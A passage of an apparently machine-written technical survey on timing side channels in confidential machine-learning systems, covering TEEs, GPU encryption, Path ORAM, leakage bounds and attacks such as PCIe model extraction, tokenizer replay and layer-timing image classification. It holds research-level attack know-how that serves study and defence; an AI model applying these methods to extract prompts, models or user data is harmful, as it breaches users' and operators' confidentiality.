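# Timing side channels on the I/O paths of machine-learning systems that use encryption and oblivious RAM

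## What an observer can still see after encryption and ORAM

A timing side channel lets an observer learn about a secret from when events happen or how long they take, without reading the secret or breaking a cipher. In a machine-learning system, the secret may be a user's prompt, the model's answer or the design of the model itself. The events are mostly movements of data, such as packets arriving from a network, reads from memory, copies to a graphics processor (GPU) or blocks coming off a disk. An I/O path is any route by which data enters or leaves the protected processor. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer on such a path. Oblivious RAM (ORAM), a scheme that re-encrypts and moves data at each access, hides which address the program requested. In their standard forms, neither hides when the transfer happens.

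The timing of traffic between the machine's parts carries information because programs do different amounts of work for different inputs. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a long answer keeps the machine busy and the traffic going for longer than a short one.

### One request, from the network to the GPU and back

When a user sends a question to a language model on a rented cloud server, TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure web pages, hides the words in transit. Anyone watching the route can still see the two endpoints and the size and arrival time of each packet. If the service streams its answer as the model writes it, the timing of the returning packets can also reflect the pace at which the model produces text.

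Users may not trust the server's owner, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to keep code and data private from the machine's operating system and administrator. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), this hardware encrypts memory with keys that the operator never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software it loaded so that a remote user can check what is running before sending anything. Intel's SGX protects one part of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so developers don't have to split their programs in two. NVIDIA extended this protection to the GPU with its H100 and kept it in the later Blackwell generation.

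Network cards and disks usually stay outside the boundary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the protected virtual machine encrypts outgoing data in its private memory and then copies the result to a staging buffer in ordinary memory that devices can reach. The device fetches the data by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU copying each byte. The host can read only ciphertext in the staging buffer, but it can see when the buffer fills and empties.

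Inside the virtual machine, the tokenizer handles the prompt first, turning text into numbers by looking up pieces of words in tables. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes why this step leaks even though the tables are in encrypted memory. A hostile operator can find out which 64-byte line of memory the tokenizer accessed. The tables keep the same layout while the server process runs, and the lookup procedure is deterministic, so someone who has located the entries can replay the lookups and recover the text. TDXRay, an earlier attack on TDX, reconstructed prompts this way with over 90% similarity to the original.

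Next the server moves data and commands over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver encrypts bulk copies with AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own package. Commands that launch GPU programs, called kernels, travel over a separate encrypted channel. On Blackwell machines with several GPUs, the NVLink connections between them are also encrypted. The server copies a small result back from the GPU at every step of text generation, so the timing of these copies follows the timing of the steps.

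The encryption leaves some metadata readable. Gu and colleagues intercepted control messages between the driver and the H100's management processor and found that the messages' contents were encrypted, but the headers of the queues that held them were in plain text. Those headers include read and write positions, which let the host track each message as it enters and leaves the queue. One header field, the element count, was enough to infer some commands' types with high accuracy. They marked confidentiality as unknown for ordinary GPU work submitted through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which runs through closed-source code.

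When a model is too large for the GPU's memory, offloading adds more traffic by keeping part of the model in host memory or on disk and moving it to the GPU when needed. Operators may also offload the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to recompute them for earlier text. Disk encryption such as Linux's LUKS hides what each block holds, but whoever runs the disk still sees the block numbers, size and time of each access.

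### What encryption did stop

Before GPU makers encrypted PCIe, an observer on that connection could read its traffic directly. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered a customer who buys a device containing a private model and wants to keep the model without paying the yearly licence. The customer owns the hardware and can attach a commercial PCIe analyser between host and GPU. Zhu and colleagues first ran models they already knew and built a database matching GPU kernels to types of network layer, because layer types are not sent explicitly over PCIe. Then they recorded the target model's traffic while it processed a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the captured packets were useful. After sorting and filtering them, they rebuilt an MNIST digit classifier and two larger image networks, VGG and ResNet, complete with weights, in 5 to 17 minutes, and repeated this on three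 consumer GPUs. The copies scored the same as the originals on 10,000 test images.

Hermes needed to read the weights, kernel code and command headers in the packets. AES-GCM encrypts all of these, so the method has nothing to parse. Gu and colleagues write only that encryption makes such snooping "more challenging". Their caution is reasonable, because an observer can still see when an encrypted connection is busy. In the same year as Hermes, *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) classified images from the timing of GPU kernels alone.

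### How Path ORAM hides addresses

The tokenizer's leak needs a different remedy because the tokenizer's contents were already encrypted. *Privacy*, Shi's lecture notes on ORAM, develops the remedy by first considering simpler schemes that fail. A program could read all of memory at every request, which leaks nothing but is far too inefficient. It could instead shuffle memory once into a secret order, which works until it needs the same block twice. An observer then starts to learn how often each block is accessed and which blocks are accessed together, so a block has to move after each access.

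*Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) gives an especially simple way to move the data. A trusted client (here, the protected processor) stores N blocks of data on an untrusted server (the memory or disk), which arranges its storage as a binary tree. Each node is a bucket that holds up to a few blocks, typically four, and the client fills any spare room with dummy blocks that look like real ones. The client privately keeps a small overflow area, the stash, and a table that assigns every block to a random leaf. A block is always either in the stash or somewhere on the path from the root to its leaf. Each access works as follows.

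1. The client looks up the block's leaf and immediately assigns the block a new leaf at random.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to the old leaf into the stash.
3. It finds the wanted block there and, if the request is a write, replaces the contents.
4. It writes the same path back, freshly encrypted. It fills the buckets from the leaf upwards with whichever stashed blocks may legitimately sit there, and uses dummies for the rest.

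On each access, the server sees the client read and rewrite the path to a random leaf. If the program asks for the same block again, the server sees a path to another random leaf. This requires moving about 2Z log₂ N blocks per access, where N is the number of blocks stored and Z is the bucket size. With a million blocks and buckets of four, the client moves about 160 blocks to obtain one.

Let y be a sequence of requests, each giving an operation (read or write), a block and any data to write. Let A(y) be the resulting sequence of accesses that the server sees. An ORAM is secure if it returns correct data except with negligible probability and if, for any two request sequences y and z of the same length, nobody but the client can feasibly tell A(y) from A(z). The server therefore cannot learn which block the client wanted, when the client last used it, whether two requests were for the same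 block, whether the requests accessed memory sequentially, or whether the client was reading or writing.

ORAM's guarantee covers only request sequences "of the same length", so the number of requests is public. Lee and colleagues, who put the tokenizer's tables inside an ORAM, note that the number of lookups follows almost directly from the prompt's length in bytes, so an observer can still estimate that length. They use padding to obscure the count and leave the prompt's length to a separate measure, which groups requests into broad size classes.

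The definition does not include time. A(y) is a list of locations without timestamps, and Shi's version likewise covers only addresses and whether each access reads or writes. Stefanov and colleagues write that, like all related work, their constructions "do not consider information leakage through the timing channel", such as when and how frequently the client makes requests. Theorists have since put limits, in bits, on how much information timing can leak.

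### Timing, size and address

Published attacks often mix these kinds of leakage, partly because an observer can use one in place of another. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of encrypted copies of different sizes to a Blackwell GPU. Their figures imply that a 1 MB copy takes about 0.14 milliseconds and a 16 MB copy about 1.7 milliseconds, so an observer who times them can tell them apart without seeing a length field. Timing is much less useful for small copies because fixed costs dominate. A 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds and a 64 KB copy about 35. Gu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the H100's control path. They timed 4,394 transfers and found that those between 8 and 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer.

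In both cases, the observer uses timing to measure the size of transfers, so padding every transfer to one length would remove the signal. The tokenizer attack needs only the sequence of addresses and would work without timestamps. Strictly speaking, timing leakage is what remains when all transfers have the same size, their number is fixed, and an observer can learn nothing from their addresses.

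In a small example of what can remain visible, a server keeps most of a model in host memory and fetches it in ten encrypted 16 MB blocks, always in the same order. It computes on each block before fetching the next. Request A has a short prompt and request B a long one, so the GPU needs more time per block for B. The transfer time below is calculated from the speed of 9.41 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured, and the computing times are invented.

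| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfers | 10 of 16 MB | 10 of 16 MB |
| Time per transfer | 1.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Gap while the GPU computes | 1 ms | 4 ms |
| Transfers start at | 0, 2.7, 5.4 … 24.3 ms | 0, 5.7, 11.4 … 51.3 ms |
| Total duration | 27 ms | 57 ms |

The list of start times is the request's timing trace. An observer who knows that the prompt is one of these two can identify it after the first gap. Each request asks for ten blocks, so the two sequences have the same length and ORAM's definition fully applies to them, but ORAM would not hide the timing difference. It would turn every fetch into a longer burst of traffic along random paths. The bursts would be equally long for A and B, but the gaps between them would still differ. Delaying A's answer until 57 milliseconds had passed would hide the difference from the user's internet provider, but it would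 not change the pattern on the PCIe connection.

### Who is watching

An observer's position determines how much of the trace it sees. The hostile host is the machine's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), or an administrator who controls them. TEEs are designed to keep this party out. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) surveyed designs for GPU TEEs and found that essentially all assume an adversary who controls the whole software stack and can passively snoop on PCIe. Such an observer sees each of the ten transfers separately and can time it accurately.

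The H100 disables its performance counters in confidential mode, and Blackwell restricts fine-grained timers on the device, which Asad and Grunseid say is specifically to avoid timing side channels. These measures do not affect the host's clock, which an administrator can still use to record when a staging buffer changes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists resistance to side channels as a separate security goal from the confidentiality of inputs and models, and a system can meet one without meeting the other.

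A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same physical machine. This observer has no special privileges and sees none of the transfers, but can detect contention, the delay that one user of a shared resource suffers because another is using it. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave the victim and the attacker separate GPUs, each with its own IOMMU, the hardware that translates and checks the memory addresses that devices use. But both IOMMUs keep their translation tables in host memory, behind the same memory controller that serves both customers' data. The attacker repeatedly reads its own buffer and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of host memory, the attacker's reads slow down, and the length of the slowdown shows how long the victim was busy.

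This channel gives a co-tenant coarser timing measurements than the host gets. When Song and colleagues had two cooperating programs signal to each other through it, the programs managed 20 bits a second, or one bit every 50 milliseconds. A co-tenant with that resolution would probably fail to separate request A from request B and would do better with answers that run for seconds. The victim's traffic also has to be sustained. Song and colleagues could not detect the traffic of a production serving system that offloaded its cache in short bursts.

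The network eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or the owner of a wireless network, has no access to the server. It sees encrypted packets going to and from the service, and can observe memory, PCIe and disk activity only through the delay it causes. Request B's answer would arrive 30 milliseconds later than A's, in addition to any delay the network added. A recording of the traffic contains both packet sizes and times, so it takes deliberate effort to determine which one leaked the secret.

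### How experiments report success

Real measurements are noisy, and traces from different secrets overlap. Suppose three requests like A take 27, 30 and 41 milliseconds, and three like B take 38, 48 and 57. Researchers use a few standard metrics to summarise how well the durations separate the two groups.

AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here there are nine ways to pair a B with an A, and B takes longer in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to rank below negative ones. Song and colleagues obtained 0.29 when they compared a victim reusing a small region of memory with an idle victim; an attacker who reversed the rule would get 0.71. They had not replicated that effect and did not rely on it. Reversing the rule after seeing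 the result is risky because the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC is never below 0.5, and is usually a little above it even for pure noise.

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. With a cut-off at 45 milliseconds, the classifier labels all three As and two of the three Bs correctly, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If a model refuses one request in a hundred, a program that always answers "not refused" is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Song and colleagues inferred refusals from duration with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. Even so, if a classifier is right 95.5% of the time on both classes and one request in a hundred is a refusal, fewer than one in five of the requests it flags will be refusals.

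Rank correlation suits secrets that are quantities, such as the length of an answer. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. With n pairs and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks in a pair. It is 1 when the orders agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Song and colleagues report 0.99 between their estimates and the true output lengths. This figure doesn't show how close the estimates were in tokens, since an attacker whose every estimate was double the true length would score 1. It also excludes failed attempts. The full procedure, which must first split a continuous recording into separate requests, ran to completion on only about two thirds of fresh victim processes.

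## How much ORAM timing can leak: definitions and bounds

ORAM's definition leaves out time, so a proof that a scheme meets it doesn't establish how much the timing of accesses can reveal. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel* (2014), Fletcher, Ren and colleagues calculated this amount for a secure processor, a trusted chip that computes on a user's encrypted data in a server whose owner may be hostile.

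The chip keeps recently used data in a cache. When a program needs something that isn't there (a cache miss), the chip fetches it from outside. In this design, each fetch is a Path ORAM access that the server's owner can time. A program's data affects which items it uses and how often it reuses them, so the data also affects when misses happen.

### A program that leaks a bit at every step

Fletcher and colleagues begin with a malicious program that reads a secret one bit at a time. The program waits if the bit is 1, and if the bit is 0 it changes a word in a part of memory it has not touched before, which forces a cache miss. If the secret is 10110, the observer sees a pause, an access, two pauses and an access, and can therefore recover the secret. The program leaks T bits in T steps, even though every access goes to a random path, as Path ORAM requires.

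Even programs that aren't designed to leak data can access ORAM at rates that depend heavily on their input. Fletcher and colleagues ran two programs from SPEC, a standard collection for comparing processors, on a simulated chip with a 1 MB cache. Perlbench accessed ORAM 80 times more often on one input than on another. Astar could have run at a single rate on one input, but on another its rate changed dramatically as it ran. Someone who knew both perlbench inputs in advance could probably tell from the rate alone which one was running.

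It is much harder to say how many bits an ordinary program leaks about an input the observer has never seen. Fletcher and colleagues treat that number as unknown and plan for a malicious program. This precaution is realistic in their model because the server may supply the program.

An attacker can detect ORAM accesses in software, without a probe on the memory bus. Path ORAM rewrites the root of its tree with fresh encryption on every access, and the root stays at a fixed memory address. If the attacker's software can read that address twice and finds different ciphertext the second time, at least one access happened in between. A physical probe would give more exact times.

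### Counting the possible traces

The bound comes from counting the timing traces a program could produce. If there are M possible traces, seeing one tells the observer which of at most M groups the secret belongs to, so the worst-case leakage is log₂ M bits.

The logarithm of the number of possible traces is the right measure of leakage because it bounds how much a trace can help an observer guess the secret. Suppose the secret is n random bits, so a blind guess is right with probability 1/2ⁿ. After seeing the trace, the observer guesses the most likely secret for that trace. If only M traces are possible, the observer can guess at most M different secrets, so the probability of being right is at most M/2ⁿ. This bound equals the probability of guessing correctly after being told log₂ M of the bits.

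The malicious program can produce 2ᵀ traces in T steps, so it can leak T bits. Ascend, an earlier secure processor, is at the other extreme. Its operator picks one access rate before the program starts. If the program requests data early, it waits for the next slot, and if it has no request when a slot arrives, the chip makes a dummy access. Every input then gives the same trace for as long as the program runs, so the timing leaks log₂ 1 = 0 bits during that time.

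Without protection, a program could start an ORAM access at any clock cycle when the ORAM is free. Each access takes 1,488 cycles on the simulated chip. Counting all the possible timing patterns over one second at 1 GHz gives a bound of roughly 5.4 million bits. Ordinary programs would leak far less, but the bound has to cover programs designed to leak.

Fletcher and colleagues propose a compromise. They divide the running time into |E| periods called epochs and allow the chip |R| different access rates. The chip may change its rate only when one epoch ends and the next begins. If it has |R| choices in each of |E| epochs, the observer can see at most |R| to the power |E| combinations, so

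leakage through access times ≤ |E| log₂ |R| bits.

With 16 epochs and 4 rates there are 4¹⁶ combinations, or 2³², and the bound is 32 bits.

The chip may use secret data to choose the rate without raising this bound, because the observer sees only the choice. At the end of each epoch, a small circuit works out how often the program needed to access ORAM and picks the nearest permitted rate. In the main experiments, the chip waits 256, 1,290, 6,501 or 32,768 cycles between finishing one access and starting the next. Other values would affect speed and power but not the bound, which depends only on the number of options. The epoch boundaries must be fixed in advance, however, because moving them based on secret data would add more possible traces.

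Each epoch lasts at least twice as long as the one before, because with epochs of equal length the leakage would grow in proportion to the running time. The first takes 2³⁰ cycles, about a second at 1 GHz. Fletcher and colleagues set an upper limit of 2⁶² cycles on any program, about 150 years. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, 32 epochs cover that time, and with four rates the bound is 64 bits. If each is four times as long, 16 epochs are enough and the bound falls to 32 bits, but a program whose needs change during a long epoch runs at the wrong rate for longer.

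### Finishing times and repeated runs

The chip returns its result as soon as the program finishes, so the observer also learns the finishing time. There are 2⁶² possible finishing times within the limit, so this can leak up to 62 more bits. To hide the finishing time completely, the chip would have to run every program for 150 years. Rounding the finishing time up to the next multiple of 2³⁰ cycles is more practical and lowers the maximum leak from 62 bits to 32.

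Bounds for separate channels add because their numbers of possible traces multiply. Without rounding, the design with 16 epochs and four rates can leak 32 bits through its access times and 62 through its finishing time, for a total of 94 bits. A design with a single fixed rate leaks nothing through access times but can leak up to 62 bits through its finishing time.

*Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (Haider, Khan and van Dijk, 2017) describes a fixed access schedule as moving leakage from the timing channel to the termination channel. A program with more cache misses waits for more slots and finishes later. Because the schedule is fixed, the number of accesses determines the whole trace. A program that makes at most n accesses can produce only n different traces, so it leaks at most log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million accesses.

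Haider and colleagues also construct a "bogus" ORAM to show how much a trace's length can leak if a definition ignores it. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's original definition of ORAM requires the traces of two access sequences to look alike only if the traces' lengths have the same distribution. The bogus ORAM satisfies this definition but leaves the program's addresses visible. It interprets the program's list of accesses as one large number x, then adds dummy accesses until the total is x. Two different lists never produce traces of the same length, so the definition never requires their traces to look alike.

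They fix this by imagining programs that run forever and requiring that the first n accesses look alike for every n. The addresses then have to be oblivious wherever the program stops, and the stopping time becomes a separate leak to measure. Stefanov and colleagues' definition for Path ORAM also rules out the bogus scheme, because it compares any two request sequences of equal length. On a secure processor, though, the requests are cache misses, and two inputs to the same program rarely cause the same number of misses.

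All these bounds apply to one run. A server that can run programs N times on the same encrypted input may learn N times as much. A one-kilobyte input has 8,192 bits, so 256 runs that each leaked 32 new bits could in principle expose all of it. The server could try to get new bits each time by changing the program or the epoch lengths between runs.

Fletcher and colleagues explain why cryptographically tying the input to one program and one set of epochs does not ensure that every run produces the same trace. Memory responds faster or slower depending on what else is using it, and the server can generate competing traffic itself. The chip may then choose different rates on each run, and each new trace may reveal something new. They instead have the chip create a fresh key for each session and erase it when the session ends, after which the server can no longer run anything on the encrypted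 input. This requires the user to stay with one processor for the whole session.

### What the protection costs in simulation

Fletcher and colleagues compared the schemes on eleven SPEC programs, each running for 200 to 250 billion instructions. The simulated chip had one simple core at 1 GHz and a 4 GB Path ORAM. Each access moved 24.2 KB to obtain one 64-byte line. The multiples below are averages relative to the same chip with unprotected memory.

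| Scheme | Running time | Power | Bound for access times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ORAM with no timing protection | 3.35× | 5.27× | No useful limit |
| Four rates, 16 epochs | 4.03× | 5.89× | 32 bits |
| One fixed rate, 300 cycles between accesses | 3.80× | 8.68× | 0 bits |

Most of the slowdown comes from ORAM itself. Adding epochs makes programs run 20% longer and use 12% more power than Path ORAM alone. The fixed rate in the table, which gave the best average speed, beats the epoch scheme by 6% on speed but uses 47% more power because the chip makes so many dummy accesses. A fixed rate with 500 cycles between accesses matched the epoch scheme's speed but used 34% more power, and one with 1,300 cycles matched its power but ran 30% slower. Compared with these two rates, the epoch scheme saves about a quarter of either the power or the time, in exchange for up to 32 bits of leakage. Even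 so, 34% of its ORAM accesses are dummies.

Halving the bound had little effect on running time or power in these tests. Making each epoch 16 times as long as the last leaves only eight epochs, which reduces the bound to 16 bits. Programs took 5% longer on average and used 3% less power. Reducing the choice of rates from 16 to 4 also halved the bound, and programs ran slightly faster but used 7% more power. Two rates were too few, because programs that needed a rate between them used much more power.

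Some programs do worse than the averages suggest. The program h264ref does mostly arithmetic at first, so the chip gives it the slowest rate. Late in the run it starts to need memory heavily, but the rate can't change until the epoch ends. When Fletcher and colleagues kept the chip at the slow rate beyond that point, the program ran 2.88 times slower than with the rate the circuit would have chosen.

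None of the eleven programs was a machine-learning model, and results from a single-core chip simulated in 2014 are weak evidence of the absolute overhead on a current server. A neural network that reads the same weights for every input would probably need fewer dummy accesses at a fixed rate than perlbench does. The comparison between the schemes is more likely to apply to such models and servers, because a fixed rate is always too fast or too slow for a program whose memory demand varies.

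### Dummy accesses have to look real

A fixed schedule protects the program only if the observer can't tell dummy accesses from real ones. Path ORAM meets this condition because it reads and rewrites a path to a random leaf in either case, but some lower-overhead designs do not meet it.

Haider and van Dijk (2016), in *Flat ORAM*, consider a weaker attacker, another customer of the same cloud who takes repeated snapshots of memory through a compromised device with direct memory access. The attacker can compare snapshots to see which locations have changed, which reveals writes but not reads. Flat ORAM therefore hides only writes, by moving each changed block to a new random location. In simulation, this slowed SPEC programs by an average of 1.6 times and a more memory-intensive set by 3 times, compared with the 2 to 10 times they give for Path ORAM.

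Suppose such a system makes one access every T cycles, and the program writes, reads and then writes again. The snapshots show a change at time 0, no change at time T and another change at time 2T. The attacker concludes that the middle access was a read, even though the schedule was regular. Each slot can now show a change or no change, so n slots allow 2ⁿ traces and the bound rises from 0 to n bits, the same as for the malicious program.

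The remedy is to disguise each read as a write. When the processor needs one block, it also reads a second block from a random location, re-encrypts it and writes it back to the same place. The contents stay the same but the ciphertext changes, so the snapshots show a change in every slot. The attacker can't tell these disguised reads from real writes, which also go to random locations. The second location is unrelated to the block the program wanted, so it reveals nothing about the read.

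Fletcher and colleagues note that their scheme would work without ORAM under the same condition. Meeting it takes extra care with ordinary memory chips, because a chip keeps the last row of data it used in a fast buffer. The next access may take more or less time depending on the row it needs, and this difference could reveal a dummy. A fixed-rate schedule for encrypted copies to a GPU must also meet the condition, though the differences that could reveal a dummy there would be of another kind.

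### The bound applied to a language model

Trace counting works for any system whose possible traces can be listed. For example, a hypothetical server hides everything about a language model's work except when the answer ends. It generates tokens at a constant pace, and each answer has between 1 and 256 tokens. An observer can therefore distinguish at most 256 cases, so an answer leaks at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

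The operator could round each answer up to 64, 128, 192 or 256 tokens by having the server run dummy steps. That would leave four possible lengths, so the bound would fall to 2 bits. If all lengths were equally common, the average answer would grow from 128.5 steps to 160, an increase of about 25%. The shortest answers would grow by the largest factor, with a single-token "yes" taking 64 steps instead of one.

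*Tunably-Oblivious Memory* (Dautrich and Ravishankar, 2015) proves the equivalent result for ORAM. Clients request many blocks at once, and the system pads the work for each query to one of λ lengths chosen in advance. The length then leaks at most log₂ λ bits per query on average, reaching that limit only if all the lengths are equally common. Allowing a few lengths can save a lot of traffic. With eight lengths, which leak at most 3 bits per query, a read-only version storing a terabyte moved 6.3 blocks for each block requested in large random queries, while the ORAM used for comparison moved 25.9.

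The proof also requires the system to hold back every result until the whole query is finished, because a client that acts on early results may reveal when they arrived. A language model that streams its answer does not meet this requirement. Suppose that in the invented example the observer could also see whether the gap before each new token was short or long. The number of traces would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁵⁵, and the bound would rise from 8 bits to just under 256. Rounding the length would barely reduce how much the longest answers could leak.

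Leakage also adds up over repeated use. A conversation with 20 answers could leak 160 bits through exact lengths and 40 through rounded ones. Erasing the session key, as Fletcher and colleagues do, would not help here, because the user sends the repeated requests.

Even a small bound can be too large, because it limits how many bits leak but not which ones. Fletcher and colleagues argue that their 32-bit bound should be compared with the size of the user's input, which is typically a few kilobytes. But a nine-digit identity number contains about 30 bits, so a program designed to leak could reveal the whole number within that bound. For a language model, one bit might be enough to show whether it refused a request. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that users tie their data to a certified program that avoids revealing the important parts, which helps only if someone can write such a program.

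An observer can also, by chance, learn more than the bound suggests. Suppose a program has only two traces, so the bound is 1 bit, and it produces the first when three secret bits are 001 and the second otherwise. If the secret is random, the observer sees the first trace one time in eight and then knows all three bits. The rest of the time, the observer only rules out 001. Similarly, if 90% of the rounded answers fell into the shortest class and the rest were spread evenly over the other three, the average leakage would be only about 0.6 bits, compared with the bound of 2 bits. But an answer in one of the rare classes would narrow the possibilities by a factor of 30.

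The bound can also overstate the leak, because it assumes perfect measurements. The unprotected chip's bound of 5.4 million bits a second doesn't prove that anyone could extract a useful secret from an honest program. An attacker has to know how traces relate to secrets, and real clocks are noisy. Only an experiment on a particular system can show how close an attacker can get to the bound.

### Machine-learning systems that use ORAM

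Several groups have built ORAM into machine-learning systems to hide which table entries or neurons an input uses. *LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) protects the training of embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for each word, product or other category. The address of an entry shows which category appeared in the training data, so it may reveal what a user watched or clicked on. The GPU acts as the trusted client, and the table is stored in host memory as a Path ORAM tree.

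Upcoming training examples are known in advance, so Rajat and colleagues place entries that will soon be needed together on the same random path, where one access can fetch several of them. This made access about five times faster than Path ORAM on data for a recommendation model and a language model. Their threat model includes a curious operating system and an attacker who probes the memory bus, but it covers only what addresses reveal. They prove that each new path is uniformly random, but don't mention timing in the threat model or the security analysis.

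*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) trains networks with very wide layers, up to hundreds of thousands of neurons, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. To save work, it updates only the neurons most relevant to each input, which it finds by looking up similar items in a hash table. A hostile host that saw which neurons the program used would learn something about the input. *TENNOR* therefore uses lookups designed for this task, whose memory accesses don't depend on the input's private values, instead of putting the whole layer in a general ORAM. These lookups ran 13 to 470 times faster than a Path ORAM version and cut one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

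They explicitly put timing attacks out of scope, but their method avoids branches and loop lengths that depend on secret values, which removes one common cause of timing differences. It also treats the number and positions of an input's non-zero features as public, so a timing difference that reflects only those reveals nothing the system promised to hide.

The ORAM-protected tokenizer built by Lee and colleagues comes closest to dealing with the problem. They state that it doesn't hide processing time, and they leave instruction timing out of scope, but they measure what an observer could learn from the number of lookups. An observer who knows how long a lookup takes can estimate that number from the total duration.

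The measurement used 20,000 real prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and assumed that the observer knew the whole list. Picking one prompt at random gives log₂ 20,000, or 14.29 bits of uncertainty. Knowing its length in bytes removes 8.75 bits. Knowing the exact number of lookups removes another 3.94 and leaves 1.60 bits, equivalent to about three equally likely candidates. Although length explains over 99% of the variation in the number of lookups, the remaining variation is enough to separate many prompts of the same length.

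Lee and colleagues then add dummy lookups to round the number of lookups up to a multiple of 1,600, which cuts the count's contribution from 3.94 bits to 0.01. The padding takes at most 91.5 milliseconds per prompt, and the server can do most of it while the GPU is busy. The prompt's length is still visible. For prompts over 500 bytes, length alone left less than 1.1 bits of uncertainty, because few long prompts in the collection have the same length. An observer would find it far harder to identify a prompt among all possible prompts than in a known list of 20,000.

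The system also uses an ORAM to turn the model's output tokens back into text. It makes one lookup for each token as soon as the model produces it. A host that can see these accesses could presumably record when each token appeared, without learning which token it was. This is the streaming case from the invented example, where the bound grew with every token.

Lee and colleagues calculated entropy from counts and did not attack a running server. For addresses, all three groups rely on proofs, so their security results don't show how much a real attacker could learn from timing. An attack on a different kind of program gives some reason for caution. Obfuscuro, an earlier tool, hides code blocks in an ORAM, but Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues (2025) found in *OBELIX* that an attacker who interrupts the processor after every instruction can tell the blocks apart by counting the instructions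 in each.

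## Experiments in which the attacker controls the host

In the Telekine study, Hunt and colleagues tested what a hostile host could learn about an encrypted image while a GPU classified it. Their attacker controls all the host's software but can't open the GPU package, never sees the unencrypted image, and doesn't use the GPU's timers or performance counters.

### Classifying encrypted images from layer times

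The victim was ResNet50, a neural network widely used for image recognition, pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. ResNet50 passes an image through a sequence of layers, many of which respond to particular features of the image. The GPU runs each layer as roughly one kernel and sends the CPU an interrupt when the kernel finishes. The host can estimate how long each layer took from the times of these interrupts.

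The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker runs images of known classes through the network and records the time of each kernel.
2. The attacker trains a second, smaller task's worth of software, the timing model, to predict an image's class from its list of kernel times.
3. When the victim submits an encrypted image, the attacker records the kernel times and gives them to the timing model.

The attacker can use any labelled images in the first step and doesn't need the victim's training data. But the kernel times must come from the victim's network or one that behaves like it. Getting them is easy for a public network such as ResNet50, and harder for a private one unless the attacker can also use the service as a customer.

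Hunt and colleagues measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained the timing model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test set. The accuracies therefore measure performance on images left out of the timing model's training.

| Possible classes | Random guessing | Timing model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% |
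| 3 | 33% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 42% |
| 30 | 3.3% | Over 1.9 times guessing, or a little over 6% |

The attacker is right 78% of the time with two classes but less than 10% of the time with 30, which is still almost twice the rate expected from guessing. The logarithm from the leakage bounds converts these results to bits so that they can be compared. If the classes are equally common, raising the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 78% is a gain of log₂(0.78/0.5), or 0.64 bits. The gain is 0.75 bits for four classes and about 0.93 for 30. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes nearly 10 bits, so this attacker would have only a small part of the information needed. A better timing model might extract more from the same measurements.

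An attack that used only the total time for each image had an accuracy close to random guessing. Differences between layers can cancel out in the total. For example, one image might take 1.02 milliseconds in one layer and 0.98 in the next, while another takes 0.98 and then 1.02. Both take 2 milliseconds, but an attacker who knows the time for each layer can distinguish them. Hunt and colleagues cite this result when they leave it to users to decide whether to disguise the total time. Their reasoning applies to a network that runs the same layers once for every image, but not to a language model, which runs longer when its answer is longer.

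Services often process several images at once to use the GPU efficiently, so Hunt and colleagues also tested batches of 32. In each batch, some images came from a target class and the rest came at random from three others. The attacker had to name the target class, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

| Share of the batch from the target class | Images, rounded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
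| 25% | 8 | 29.3% |
| 40% | 13 | 33.0% |
| 60% | 19 | 41.0% |
| 80% | 26 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 29 | 56.1% |
| 100% | 32 | 65.4% |

A batch drawn entirely from one class is easier to identify than a single image (65.4% against 42%). A larger batch makes the GPU do more of the operations that leak, and unusual images have less effect on the total for each layer. But the target class has to fill about 60% of the batch before the attack does as well as it does on one image. A server that combines images from unrelated customers would rarely produce such a batch, though one customer who uploads a folder of similar medical scans might. The 29.3% in the top row means little in practice, because the target class in that row has about as many images as each of the other classes.

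Repeated measurements can make timing attacks on GPUs much more accurate. Wang and Oswald list an attack by Ahn and colleagues (2021) that used 100,000 timing samples to recover all 16 bytes of the last-round AES key. The attacker could combine the samples because the key stayed the same. But a user normally submits a photograph once, which gives the host only one noisy list of kernel times.

### Why the image affects the time

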